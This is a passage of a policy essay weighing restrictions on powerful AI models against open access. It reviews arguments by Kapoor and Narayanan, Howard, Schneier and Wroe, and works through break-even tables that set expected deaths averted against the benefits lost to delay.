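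Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry that if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on keeping them scarce would be in more danger than one that had used the time to improve its defences. They also argue that software defenders have coped with a similar change before. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

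That history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage during the transition, that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They have in mind action to improve security, but their example does not show that a short delay would have been useless.

Howard (2023) raised the objection about power before the current models existed. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A government that insisted on safety would therefore let the public use only a limited service, while a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, had the full model. He feared that the board issuing licences could become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred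 regulating risky uses, securing places such as chemical laboratories, and letting as many people as possible use AI to find and counter threats.

Some of this looks prescient. The public now gets Fable 5 with filters, while organisations that Anthropic and the government trust get Mythos 5. But Howard expected limits on computing power to be impossible to enforce, because volunteers could train models together on their gaming computers. Three years later, the most advanced models still come from a few companies with enormous data centres. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because only its use causes harm, which is hard to reconcile with his warning that thieves could easily copy one.

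Like Toner, Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security) that a ban only delays the problem. Attackers may not need a better model, because a cheaper one can do much of what Mythos does when clever software directs its work. A company in Prague reproduced the few cyber capabilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Schneier wants to reduce the companies' power in another way, through public funding for open models whose origins and biases people can inspect, so that private companies no longer make every choice about safety in secret.

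Public models would help a school or a clinic that distrusts Anthropic or cannot afford it. But Schneier admits that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI for harm, and this would apply to publicly funded models too. If the public could download these models, anyone could remove their safeguards. His argument is stronger for giving the public more control over AI than for giving everyone its most dangerous capabilities.

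### When giving everyone the same tools fails

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that safety depends on a balance of power, in which the law-abiding majority uses AI to defend itself against the rest. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that this is like giving everyone on Earth a very big gun and hoping the good people shoot better. Nothing guarantees a stable balance, and a lot of damage could happen before one emerged.

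Giving attackers and defenders the same model favours attackers where attack is easier than defence. Suppose 1,000 hospitals and an attacker all use the same model. Each hospital has five serious flaws and a 90 per cent chance of repairing each one. The chance that it repairs all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so some 410 hospitals remain vulnerable, and the attacker needs only one. Withholding the model from everyone would leave more flaws unrepaired, but fewer attackers could find them. The best arrangement is to give hospitals the model first and pay someone to do the repairs.

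Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, which seems right because defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate people. The exception supports giving wide access to defensive cyber tools after a short head start, while limiting help with pathogens much more tightly. Wroe thinks that a strategy with such a large exception cannot be reliable against cyberattacks either, but that goes too far given how much faster software can be repaired.

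### The break-even calculation

In the earlier illustrative example, a four-month restriction averted 0.07 percentage points of risk. If the attack would have killed a million people, that is about 670 expected deaths averted. But the restriction would also delay whatever good the model could do. The delay that cancels the benefit is:

break-even delay in years = expected deaths averted ÷ lives the delayed benefit would save each year

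| Lives the benefit would save each year | Delay that cancels 670 expected deaths averted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 months |
| 2,000 | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 24 days |
| 100,000 | 2.4 days |

Suppose the model would lead to a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year. If the restriction delayed that medicine by more than 24 days, the delay would cause more deaths than the restriction prevented. However, delaying the model by four months would not necessarily delay the medicine by four months, because researchers might do the same work with an older model or spend the time on other steps.

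The security benefits lost during a delay are less likely to cancel the gain on their own. Suppose attacks on hospitals contribute to 500 deaths a year, and defenders with the model could prevent a fifth of them. A four-month delay would then result in about 33 deaths. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths. At the $13 million per death used by transport regulators, 670 deaths are worth about $8.7 billion. Internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $7 billion every four months. Even if the model could prevent all those reported losses, the benefit lost during the delay would not quite cancel the gain, although unreported losses could change the answer.

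These results depend heavily on the inputs. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many lives a year the model would have to save for a four-month delay to break even.

| Assumption changed | Expected deaths averted | Break-even lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 2,000 |
| Baseline risk of 0.1% a year, not 1% | 67 | 200 |
| No attacker has a substitute, rather than half | 1,300 | 4,000 |
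| Uplift of 2.62, not 1.4 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| Uplift of 0.74, not 1.4 | −430 | None; the restriction already costs lives |
| 100 million deaths, not 1 million | 67,000 | 200,000 |

The estimated death toll has the largest effect on the decision to restrict a model. Two people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to restrict it if one expects the worst attack to kill a million people and the other expects 100 million, and no laboratory trial can settle that disagreement.

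Doubling the restriction to eight months doubles both the deaths averted and the benefits lost, so the length doesn't change which is greater, as long as attackers have to wait the full eight months too. Once an open-weight model catches up, extending the restriction protects nobody. Honest users could also switch to the open-weight model, but a hospital would probably take longer than a criminal.

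A government can choose how much useful work a restriction blocks. Suppose the model would save 20,000 lives a year. Withholding it entirely for four months would lose about 6,700 lives, ten times as many as the restriction would save. If the government blocked only detailed help with pathogens for unvetted users, and this delayed 1 per cent of the benefit, the loss would be about 67 lives. Even if half the attackers got round this narrower block, it would still prevent about 330 expected deaths.
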